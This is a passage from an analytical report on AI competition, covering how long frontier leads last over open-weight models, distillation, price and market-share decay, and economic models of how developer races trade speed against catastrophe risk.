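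In those years a company usually needed its own specialists and data to use AI, which favoured large firms. A small firm can start a chatbot subscription for almost nothing, so generative AI could narrow the gap in access even if it widens the gap in results. This happened among very small businesses in the Kenyan trial, where every owner in the AI group had the same adviser but only some of them profited.

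### Do firms adopt because rivals do?

In the delivery example, a firm has to install the software once its rivals have it. If managers think this way about AI, news that rivals are ahead should make them hurry.

Cullen, Faia and colleagues tested whether firms change their plans to use AI or robots when they learn how many of their competitors use them. The experiment, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark*, covered about 3,000 Italian firms in a regular Bank of Italy survey. The researchers asked each firm what share of its competitors used these technologies, then gave a randomly chosen half of the firms the true figure for firms of their size in their sector. On average, the firms' guesses were about 25 percentage points too low. The informed firms raised their estimates, and more of them planned to use robots by 2027, but their plans for AI hardly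 changed.

About half of the firms already intended to use AI by 2027, so fewer were left to persuade. The researchers also suggest that firms learn more from a rival's use of robots than from its use of AI, because factories buy robots when they expect them to be profitable, while many firms are only trying AI out. A manager who hears that 60% of competitors "use AI" learns little about whether it has helped them.

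Even the result for robots does not show that fear of rivals drives adoption. A firm might buy robots because it fears losing customers, or because it takes competitors' purchases as a sign that robots work. Evidence from concentrated industries suggests that both motives play a part, but the study could not separate them. It also measured plans rather than purchases, and did not examine whether firms would skip safety checks to adopt sooner. The study is still evidence against the simplest account of a race among adopters, in which each firm rushes to adopt AI as soon as it learns that others have.

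### Who keeps the gain

A software seller's share of the gain depends on how much competition it faces. Suppose only one company sells the route-planning software in the delivery example. The software saves each delivery firm $10 a job, so the seller can charge $9, and the price of a delivery falls only from $100 to $99. If a second company sells equally good software, the two sellers undercut each other until the fee barely covers their costs. If that fee is $1, the price of a delivery falls to $91. The delivery firms earn $10 a job in both cases, so competition between sellers changes only how the saving is divided between delivery customers and the software sellers.

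A software seller with no competitors gains from every new firm that adopts its product. Ten delivery firms that all need the software are worth ten times as much to the seller as one would be, and any firm that stopped buying while the others continued would be at a disadvantage.

In 2003, Carr thought that companies would go on paying heavily for computing long after it had stopped giving them a competitive advantage, as they do for electricity and telephones. He also noted that a few very profitable companies often end up supplying standardised technologies. "The winners will do very well; the losers will be gone," he wrote of the companies then competing to become computing utilities.

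Early sales figures fit the view that suppliers can prosper before their customers do. In the first quarter of 2026, while most organisations were reporting no effect on profit, Google's cloud business grew by 63% and Amazon's by 28%, according to The Next Web. These figures measure revenue rather than profit, and they include much besides AI. The five largest builders of data centres were also on course to spend more than $650 billion that year, which makes sense only if their customers eventually gain enough to keep paying. Fear of falling behind can support demand for a while, but firms won't pay indefinitely for software that costs more than it saves.

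History suggests that customers will eventually get most of the benefit. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that between 1948 and 2001, innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the value of new technology to society as profit beyond a normal return on their investment. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

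That average should make developers doubt that they will capture much of AI's value, but even a small share could be a large sum. If AI eventually created $10 trillion of value, 2.2% would be $220 billion. The average also combines inventions that rivals copied at once with a few that made their owners extremely rich, and a developer that hopes to be among those few still has a reason to race. Its chances depend on how long it can sell something that no other developer can match.

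## How long a lead lasts among frontier AI models

A developer that released the best AI model on the market in 2026 usually had a few months before anyone could download one as good. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Most are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's own service or a partner's. Open-weight models have trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. Researchers regularly measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, so this is one of the best-documented kinds of diffusion in AI.

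### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to count the time since a leader first reached the follower's score on a set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026. Kimi scored about as high as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December no other open-weight model had scored higher than Kimi, so the lag for open-weight models had grown to 93 days.

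Other major open-weight releases arrived roughly two to six months behind. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

A lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better, and then it drops. It also depends on whether the follower's release is dated from when it sells access or when it publishes the weights. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when the lag was only about 52 days. That date matters more to a developer that is losing customers, while the release date of the weights matters more to a government that worries about people running the model without supervision.

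Estimates based on other tests and rules range from four to ten months. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one index, and its *Open-weight models* adds an estimate for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 separate benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own.

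| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | The same, on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | The same, on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |

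Some of the variation in estimates comes from the definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as caught up if noise in the test scores could explain the difference. If it required a higher score, its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six.

The choice of tests matters even more. Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, or adjust a model until it does well on them, but they can't easily do this with questions they have never seen. Open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, which suggests that their developers rely on such preparation more than developers of closed models do. But the private results may exaggerate the lag, because private testers often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores.

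Results for hacking depend on the length of the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models four months older. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old model overall and a four-month-old one in hacking, so hacking skills do not always spread more slowly than others.

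A model's lag in hacking ability can also be deliberate. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights.

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China's lag behind the United States is similar. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and won a web-coding comparison, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six.

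### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the lag in its newer figure is shorter. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras. With each new era, the time open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model halved, though three eras are very little evidence for a trend.

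Other measures suggest that the lead is growing instead. Epoch AI's average lag was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Both trends could be real, because followers may be getting faster at copying the first model of a new kind while the leader is also getting faster at improving on it.

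Frontier models also improve more in a month than they used to. thezvi wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models, "but the months are denser now". Raschka's scores support this. The frontier rose about 14 points in the 84 days between reaching Ergo's level and K3.1 Pro's, then 31 points in the next 93 days. If a point represents the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale, a three-month lag in December was about twice as large a gap in ability as in the summer.

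### Unreleased models and closed rivals

All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low, because closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Suppose a closed developer finishes a model five months before releasing it, while an open-weight developer releases a comparable one a month after finishing it. If the open-weight release comes three months after the closed one, the open-weight model was finished seven months after the closed model.

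A hidden lead brings in no subscriptions, but it matters in a race to build a powerful or dangerous system first. Rivals also can't be sure how far behind they are, so the real situation lies somewhere between the public-information and no-information versions of the 2013 race model.

The open-weight lag also differs from the lead in the race models, because a developer's nearest competitor may sell a closed model too. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, four developers had models within five points of one another on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Willison reported that Anthropic's best model scored 58, K3.1 Pro scored 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google each scored 53.

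Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, looked at the leading models of four developers and counted rival releases of similar or greater ability. Each model faced 48 to 74 such releases, more than one every two weeks. A developer may therefore be months ahead of any model people can download but only weeks ahead of its nearest competitor.

### How capabilities spread

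In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with so much less computing power stay close to the frontier.

Developers behind the leader can copy ideas from published research, or just from the news that something works. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Several developers built their own within months, some with several times less computing. But even a follower that understands a new method immediately may need three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps working.

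Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. But they move both to and from the leading developers, and the richest developers can outbid the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Leaders also read their followers' papers. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas and hiring rivals' researchers do much to overcome a tenfold difference in computing power.

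*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much raw computing and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective, so the same budget can do almost four times as much. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

Followers gain more from distillation, which means sending a leader's stronger model many questions and training their own model on the answers. Researchers transferred much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to other models with about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

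A small model can learn only part of what a larger one can do. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model of 7 billion parameters 49.1% and one of 1.5 billion 33.8%. Distillation may also pass on some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for K3's weakness in hacking, which would make sense if American models refused most questions about hacking.

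Developers disagree about how much Chinese models owe to distillation. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that American companies want Washington to regulate distillation. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, replies that Moonshot improved K3.1 Pro after American developers had strengthened their defences against it. This is only modest evidence that Moonshot can improve its models without distillation, because K3.1 Pro was trained further from K3 and would have kept anything K3 had already learned from rivals.

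Some followers are simply good at building models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives this as the simplest explanation for the progress of Z.ai, which has been building language models since 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Releasing a model's weights is the fastest way to spread its capabilities to adopters, who get them on the day of release. Open weights are less useful to a developer that wants to build the next model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information needed to count as fully open source. A competitor can run and modify such a model but can't reproduce it from scratch.

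### Why a small budget might catch up

Gundlach and colleagues argue that even enormous spending will eventually buy little advantage. They start with a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. For a model trained efficiently with C computing operations, they use

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computing reduces the 1.7 of error, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in computing removes about 30% of the remaining error above 1.7, so each increase reduces the error by less than the one before.

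They then compare two developers that both begin with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. One always trains with $1,000. The other's budget grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms, so their effective computing grows 3.9-fold and 14-fold a year respectively. After t years the difference in loss is

gap = 1070 × [(10²⁰ × 3.9^t)^(−0.155) − (10²⁰ × 14^t)^(−0.155)]

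| Years | Loss with fixed budget | Loss with growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

At first the richer developer removes errors much faster, so the gap widens, peaking after a little over three years. By then the richer developer is nearing 1.7 and has little left to gain, while the poorer one can still improve a lot. In year ten the richer developer spends about $340 million and the poorer one still spends $1,000, but the gap is less than half its peak.

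The poorer developer's lag in time keeps growing. It would be about five years behind its rival after ten years and almost ten years behind after twenty. The gap in loss closes only because those extra years lower the rival's loss so little. Real open-weight developers have stayed months behind rather than years, which suggests that their budgets have grown too.

People who only want to run a model should catch up sooner than people who want to train one, because the cost of running models has fallen faster. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models had come much closer to the best models on a knowledge test. Their data on training were inconclusive, and the gap in training may even have been growing.

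They are also unsure how far the formula applies. It describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human writing, but developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot, for example, improved K3.1 Pro mainly with more reinforcement learning. A model trained this way may learn things that no human text contains, with no obvious floor on its error.

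A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability. Arithmetic makes up little of what people write, so predicting it correctly lowers loss only slightly, but a model has to learn the rules to do it. In direct competition, a slight advantage may be enough to win, as it is for a sprinter or a high-frequency trader. Gundlach and colleagues accept that competitors with fast-growing computing might keep extending their lead in such settings, at least until they approach perfect play.

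### How quickly a model loses its customers

A short lead would matter less if customers stayed with the model they chose first. Zhang and colleagues tested this with weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models by changing one line of code. They followed 62 frontier models from the fourth week after launch. The typical model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and three-quarters within twenty weeks. After a year, it had about 4% of its original share left.

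Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on the method of calculation, but they were sometimes the main cause of the loss. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned over 80% of the revenue on OpenRouter, then lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

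A model can lose market share without losing income if the market grows fast enough. Over a typical model's first year, revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold, so the median model still on sale earned only 8% less than before. But OpenRouter grew unusually fast. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, an ageing model's income would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

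OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch models. Large companies with negotiated contracts are missing from the data and probably switch more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, loyalty varied by task. A frontier model's share of programming work halved in nine weeks, but its share of role-play took seven months to halve, and its share of translation did not shrink.

A developer's know-how keeps its value longer than any one model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next models loses 40% to 50% of its value a year, while a single frontier model loses 96%. Much of a developer's reward for a successful model is therefore a better starting position for the next one.

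### Prices and profits

Competition has made AI much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues find that the quality-adjusted price of using a model fell by 71% a year. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model, so customers saved money by moving to new ones. Mozilla estimates that the lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Prices can also rise, as when DeepSeek raised its charge for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026.

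Open-weight models are a large part of this competition. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by text processed, and that most corporate work does not need the smartest model. K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. On tasks in AISI's hacking tests that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

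But the leading closed developers still had plenty of customers. By August 2026 Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of more than $65 billion a year, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They say some investors fear that cheap open models will eventually destroy the leading developers' profit margins.

Diffusion would have reduced the reward for leading if the price of access to a model fell close to the cost of running it. Revenue alone cannot show whether this is happening, because it does not separate that price from the running cost. In April 2026 Epoch AI wrote that AI companies were not yet profitable, mainly because of research costs, so selling access to an existing model may be profitable even if staying at the frontier is not.

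### Why companies keep investing

Short leads and falling prices have not reduced investment. Zhang and colleagues cite plans by the four largest American cloud providers to spend about $325 billion in 2025, and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026. Most of the money goes to buildings and chips, which can train and run many generations of models, so a company that falls behind in one generation can still use them for the next.

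The simplest explanation is that companies still expect large rewards. Frontier models are soon replaced, but the market has been growing so fast that even a modest share may be worth a great deal.

Fear of falling behind could produce the same spending. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a one-unit advantage in ability, where a unit reflects how much models typically differ, multiplies a model's market share about fifteenfold. By their estimate, if a developer with a fifth of the market stopped improving while its rivals advanced by one unit a year, its share would fall below 2% within a year. They compare this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place.

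The delivery firms in the earlier example faced the same problem once all their rivals had the route-planning software. The incentive to win can therefore remain strong even when the winner's profit is small, because losing would cost so much.

Another explanation, from Epoch AI, is that computing power largely decides who can compete at the frontier. If that is right, each company spends partly to stay among the few that can afford to build the next model, much as only a handful of trading firms can afford to compete over microseconds. Skipping safety tests would do little for a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power, but if two developers have similar budgets, saving a few weeks on testing could still decide which one releases first.

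These explanations are compatible, and the spending figures do not show which matters most. That would become clearer if growth slowed, because companies attracted by a large prize would cut back as their expectations fell, while companies afraid of falling behind would find it hard to cut back before their rivals did.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that developers invest less than would be best for society, because a better model helps customers more than it hurts competing developers. The calculation includes profits, customers' gains and the cost of computing, but not the risk of accidents, so it can't show whether a faster race is worth its dangers.

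### If AI does the research

Leads could start to grow if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. A developer with a better model and more computing power can run more and better automated researchers than its rivals. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains from this so far were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. The leaders could then extend their leads even if their advantage in computing power stayed the same.

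Suppose the next generation of models would take human researchers twelve months to develop without AI. The leader's AI doubles the speed of research, so the leader finishes in six months. The follower has a weaker model and fewer chips, so its research is only one and a half times as fast and takes eight months. The lead grows by two months, and grows again in the next generation if the difference in speed remains.

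The result changes if the follower can rent the leader's model. With enough computing power, both would then work at the same speed, and the follower could still copy whatever the leader published. How long a lead lasts therefore depends heavily on whether developers sell their best research models or keep them private. Keeping them private would also stop rivals from training on the models' outputs.

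The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The frontier advanced about twice as fast after September as over the summer, by Raschka's scores, and the lag on private benchmarks has grown since early 2025. One would expect both if leaders had begun to benefit more from their own AI. But open-weight models got closer to the frontier in hacking over roughly the same period, and in October K3.1 Pro came within three points of the best model on Artificial Analysis's index.

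None of these measures separates automated research from other causes, such as larger data centres. They also leave out unreleased models, where an advantage from automated research would probably appear first.

If leads do start to grow in this way, the danger may be greatest before they do. In the 2013 race model, a leader that is far ahead can take more precautions. But while competitors are still close, each would know that a lead of a few weeks could grow until nobody could overcome it. A small lead would then matter far more than it does now, and a developer could secure one by skipping a round of tests.

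## Two models and an experiment on racing with close rivals

Gan models the period in which AI takes over AI research and estimates how much of the developers' hurry comes from competition. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms would slow down voluntarily. Both models include a shared hazard, which baseball lacked. In both, the danger depends less on how close the rivals are than on whether one can still pull ahead.

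### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's takeoff period begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. At full speed, each puts 50% into capability research and 5% into safety, and the period lasts 18 months. Research speeds up as the models get better at it, so the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only 3.

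A capable model adds some risk of catastrophe every month it is in use, and training a stronger one adds more because nobody yet knows how it will behave. A catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three. Safety research reduces both risks, and its results accumulate, so a slower developer knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability. However, it also spends longer at each level.

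The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the chance is 75%. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. At full speed V is 0.083, so if all three developers took a month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

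### Why each developer hurries

A developer that arrives a month sooner gets its money a month sooner, which Gan values at 0.25%. It also improves its odds of winning the prize, which in this model is commercial leadership at the end of the period. If each surviving developer is worth 1 and the leader gets an extra 3, three evenly matched developers each expect 1 plus a third of 3, or 2. Arriving a month before the others raises a developer's chance of leading from 33.3% to about 35%, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of what it expects. Arriving a month sooner is therefore worth 2.75% in total.

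When only one developer hurries, it adds only a third as much hazard as all three would add together. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if V is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Gan calls this figure the hurdle. Racing developers keep speeding up until the value of a month reaches it:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, and r is the 0.25% gained by being paid a month sooner. κ is decisiveness, here 7.5% a month, so a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. π is the prize as a share of everything the developers stand to gain, here one half. The first part of the hurdle is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%.

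A rule that set the same research share for every developer would remove most of this. The developers would all arrive together, so speed would not improve anyone's odds, and each would count the whole hazard instead of a third of it. Their hurdle for accepting a month's delay would be a safety benefit of 0.25%, one thirty-third of what a racing developer demands.

| Case | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
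|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing, half the decisiveness | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three, with speed irrelevant to the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

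One developer acting alone achieves much less. If it cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Extra safety work is also less effective in a race. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, they respond by putting 75% of their computing into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety share would cut the risk to 4%.

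### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set decisiveness at the level that would make three developers choose to spend half their computing on research. The model therefore shows only how decisive the contest would have to be for developers to race this fast, not that competition produces this speed.

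A smaller prize would reduce racing most in the scenarios where racing is most dangerous. When the risk at full speed is 75%, removing the contest first from Gan's three-developer race closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If he first makes each developer count all the hazard it creates, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. When the risk at full speed is 25%, the two figures are 69% and 20%. If that risk is below about 12%, impatience and disregard for others would be enough to make developers race at full speed even without a prize.

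The 69-month takeoff looks less realistic than the 18-month one. Its developers can finish with so little research only because their computing power doubles every six months regardless of what they do, growing almost 3,000-fold by the end. Investors might not pay for that growth if progress slowed so much. The benefit of delay also depends on safety research producing useful knowledge at a steady rate. If it produced none, waiting would only add months of exposure to risk, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

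### When every finding is published at once

Gan also considers complete diffusion, in which every developer publishes each capability finding immediately, so all of them work from the same frontier. If one developer does more research, everyone's arrival comes forward equally, and that developer gains no advantage. The extra research also changes the whole industry's hazard and the developer's own timing in the same proportion, so the developer has no reason to discount the danger. The hurdle falls to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule.

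This differs from the 2013 race model because rivals in that model can get ahead by cutting corners, so two equal rivals with public capabilities take no precautions at all. In Gan's case nobody can get ahead this way, because whatever a developer learns by hurrying reaches its competitors the same day. High-frequency traders are also nearly equal, but one who is a microsecond faster still wins the trade.

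With immediate publication, one developer still becomes the market leader and gains as much from it as before, but no developer can improve its chances of leading by being faster. Diffusion, if it is complete, can therefore weaken the incentive to race without reducing what the winner gains.

Gan lists three ways real releases fall short. First, they come late. If a developer keeps a finding to itself for four months, roughly the open-weight lag by some estimates, its odds against each rival rise by 35%, and its chance of leading a field of three rises from 33% to 40%. Second, developers keep some research private, and an advantage in that research gives them a reason to speed up again. Third, the model leaves out foreign rivals, who can also read published findings. A foreign developer that read everything and published nothing could still pull ahead.

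Actual open-weight releases differ greatly from this ideal. Developers that publish their weights are mostly followers, while the leaders keep their best methods secret. A follower's release lets other followers catch up but does nothing to stop the leader from pulling ahead.

### When diffusion only adds competitors

Diffusion that falls short of the ideal may just add more developers at the frontier. Each new one raises the hurdle in Gan's formula, because every developer takes a smaller share of the hazard into account and has one more rival to take the prize from. But diffusion may also shrink the prize. The formula gives the following hurdles, with the prize measured relative to the value of a developer that survives without leading.

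| Developers | Prize | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.3% a month |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 8.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 6.3% |

If diffusion raises the number of developers from three to five and halves the prize, the two effects almost cancel out and the race is about as fast as before. The race slows only if the prize falls by about half or more.

These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are, so each developer is less dangerous when there are five than when there are three. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but is hard to believe. If each developer's hazard is fixed instead, the hurdle peaks at three developers and falls to 7.5% for five, so each of the five may race a little more slowly. The total risk still rises with the number of developers in all the cases Gan calculated, from one to five,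 because there are more developers who can cause a catastrophe.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, crowding pushes firms towards speed even when they share a fixed pool of resources. Gan's new developers bring their own computing power, so that increase could partly explain his result. The fixed pool shows that more competitors can push firms towards speed even without more resources.

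Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, where success is still worth having, extra resources make AGI less likely to end in catastrophe, but above it they make catastrophe more likely. Cheaper chips and better algorithms resemble extra resources because they let each developer do more with the same money. By this reasoning, the same advance could make a race between two developers safer and a race among ten more dangerous.

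The models disagree about how rivals respond to restraint. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. With three developers and a prize of exactly 3, when one developer slows slightly, the other two don't change speed. If diffusion shrank the prize below 3, they would speed up in response to the slowdown. Each would have a better chance of winning against a slower competitor, and with a modest prize that makes a little extra speed more worthwhile.

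Polborn (2025), one of the three economists behind the fragmentation result, had earlier argued the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, that two competitors are the worst case and additional ones make everyone more careful. In his model, each competitor decides how few restrictions to put on its technology. Fewer restrictions make it stronger, but the competitor with the fewest determines the risk for all. A competitor that drops more restrictions than the others therefore causes all the added risk, however many competitors there are, while the slight advantage in strength it gains is less likely to decide the winner in a large field.

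So whether crowding is dangerous depends partly on whether it dilutes responsibility. In Gan's main version, each of five developers causes a fifth of the hazard, but in Polborn's model a single reckless developer causes all of it. Polborn's result also holds only if the prize is fairly small. By his formula, three competitors are more reckless than two if winning is worth more to them than avoiding the catastrophe.

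In Polborn's model, though, a small prize does not always restrain competitors. If a slightly stronger competitor is almost certain to win, all of them drop their restrictions completely, even when they value victory far less than they fear disaster. A shrinking prize would do little to slow such a race until a slight advantage became less decisive.

### When firms can watch each other

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full racing speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in society's preparations, rises steadily at less than full racing speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk may grow as the firm gets further above it.

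Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with what they call pacing. In pacing, firms that are level at the threshold both advance exactly as fast as safety does. If one is ahead, the follower races to catch up. The leader may race a little further, then pauses until the threshold or the follower reaches the leader's position. If both firms are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety would take so long that they race anyway.

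An example with invented numbers shows when each pattern holds. Racing adds 40 percentage points to a firm's annual profit growth, and its rival's racing subtracts 30, so each firm's profit grows by 10% a year if both race. Safety advances at half of racing speed. If both firms slow to that speed, each firm's growth falls by 5 points, to 5%. If only one slows down, its growth falls by 20 points, half of the 40 that racing adds. When the risk above the threshold is constant, these two losses, 5 and 20 points, are the boundaries between three regions.

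| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race, since even a joint slowdown costs more than it saves |
| 5% to 20% | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20% | Pacing can last but constant racing can't, since slowing down pays even against a rival that races |

In the middle region, both firms would rather pace together, but neither wants to slow down while the other races. They can keep pacing if each expects the other to race permanently once it sees a departure from pacing. Faster progress in safety widens the range of risks at which pacing can last. So does patience, because a patient firm cares more about the higher risks that come later in a race.

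Diffusion changes this picture by reducing the value of being ahead. Suppose customers can switch to copies so easily that a firm's own racing adds only 20% a year to its profit and a rival's takes away only 10%. Joint racing still adds 10%, so the lower boundary stays at 5%. But slowing down alone now costs only 10 points, so constant racing is no longer stable above a yearly risk of 10%. Reducing the value of being ahead therefore makes restraint possible in cases where each firm previously had to race if its rival did.

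A close follower is also less of a threat here than in the 2013 model. A leader that pauses gives up its lead, and it loses less if that lead is small. Once the firms are level, they can advance together, because each can respond as soon as the other speeds up. In the 2013 model, the leader has no chance to respond.

The model has only two firms, and both know where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their models are. If one thinks the yearly risk is 3% and the other thinks it is 15%, only the second has any reason to pace. A third firm would make cooperation harder, since a single defector could bring back the race.

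### Hidden capabilities

Pacing depends on each firm seeing what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that is permanent, even if its rival starts racing too once it notices. A longer delay increases what a firm gains by cheating.

In the middle region, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. If the firms in the first example above discount future profits at 15% a year, and the yearly risk above the threshold is 6%, pacing can survive a delay of up to about 8 months. At 10%, it can survive a delay of more than three years, because firms that fear disaster more have less reason to exploit secrecy. If the risk is below 5%, even a very short delay is too long, and if it is above 20%, pacing can survive any delay.

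Developers often keep their best systems private for months, so these limits could matter in practice. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator follow progress inside the firms, so rivals would learn of it sooner. However, a weakness of their version with hidden capabilities is that it assumes a system creates no risk until its developer deploys it. In Gan's model, training a stronger system is itself dangerous, so a secret race could cause a disaster before a rival could respond.

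Sharing information can also backfire. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that discovers a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn others. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests that the developer has made progress. If it makes the developer look like a strong enough competitor, the rival sometimes makes its next research investment sooner, even though the warning has proved the danger. This hurts advanced developers most, so they withhold warnings more often. Paying developers to report brings more warnings but makes each one more likely to prompt a rival to speed up. A narrower confidential channel can greatly reduce that response.

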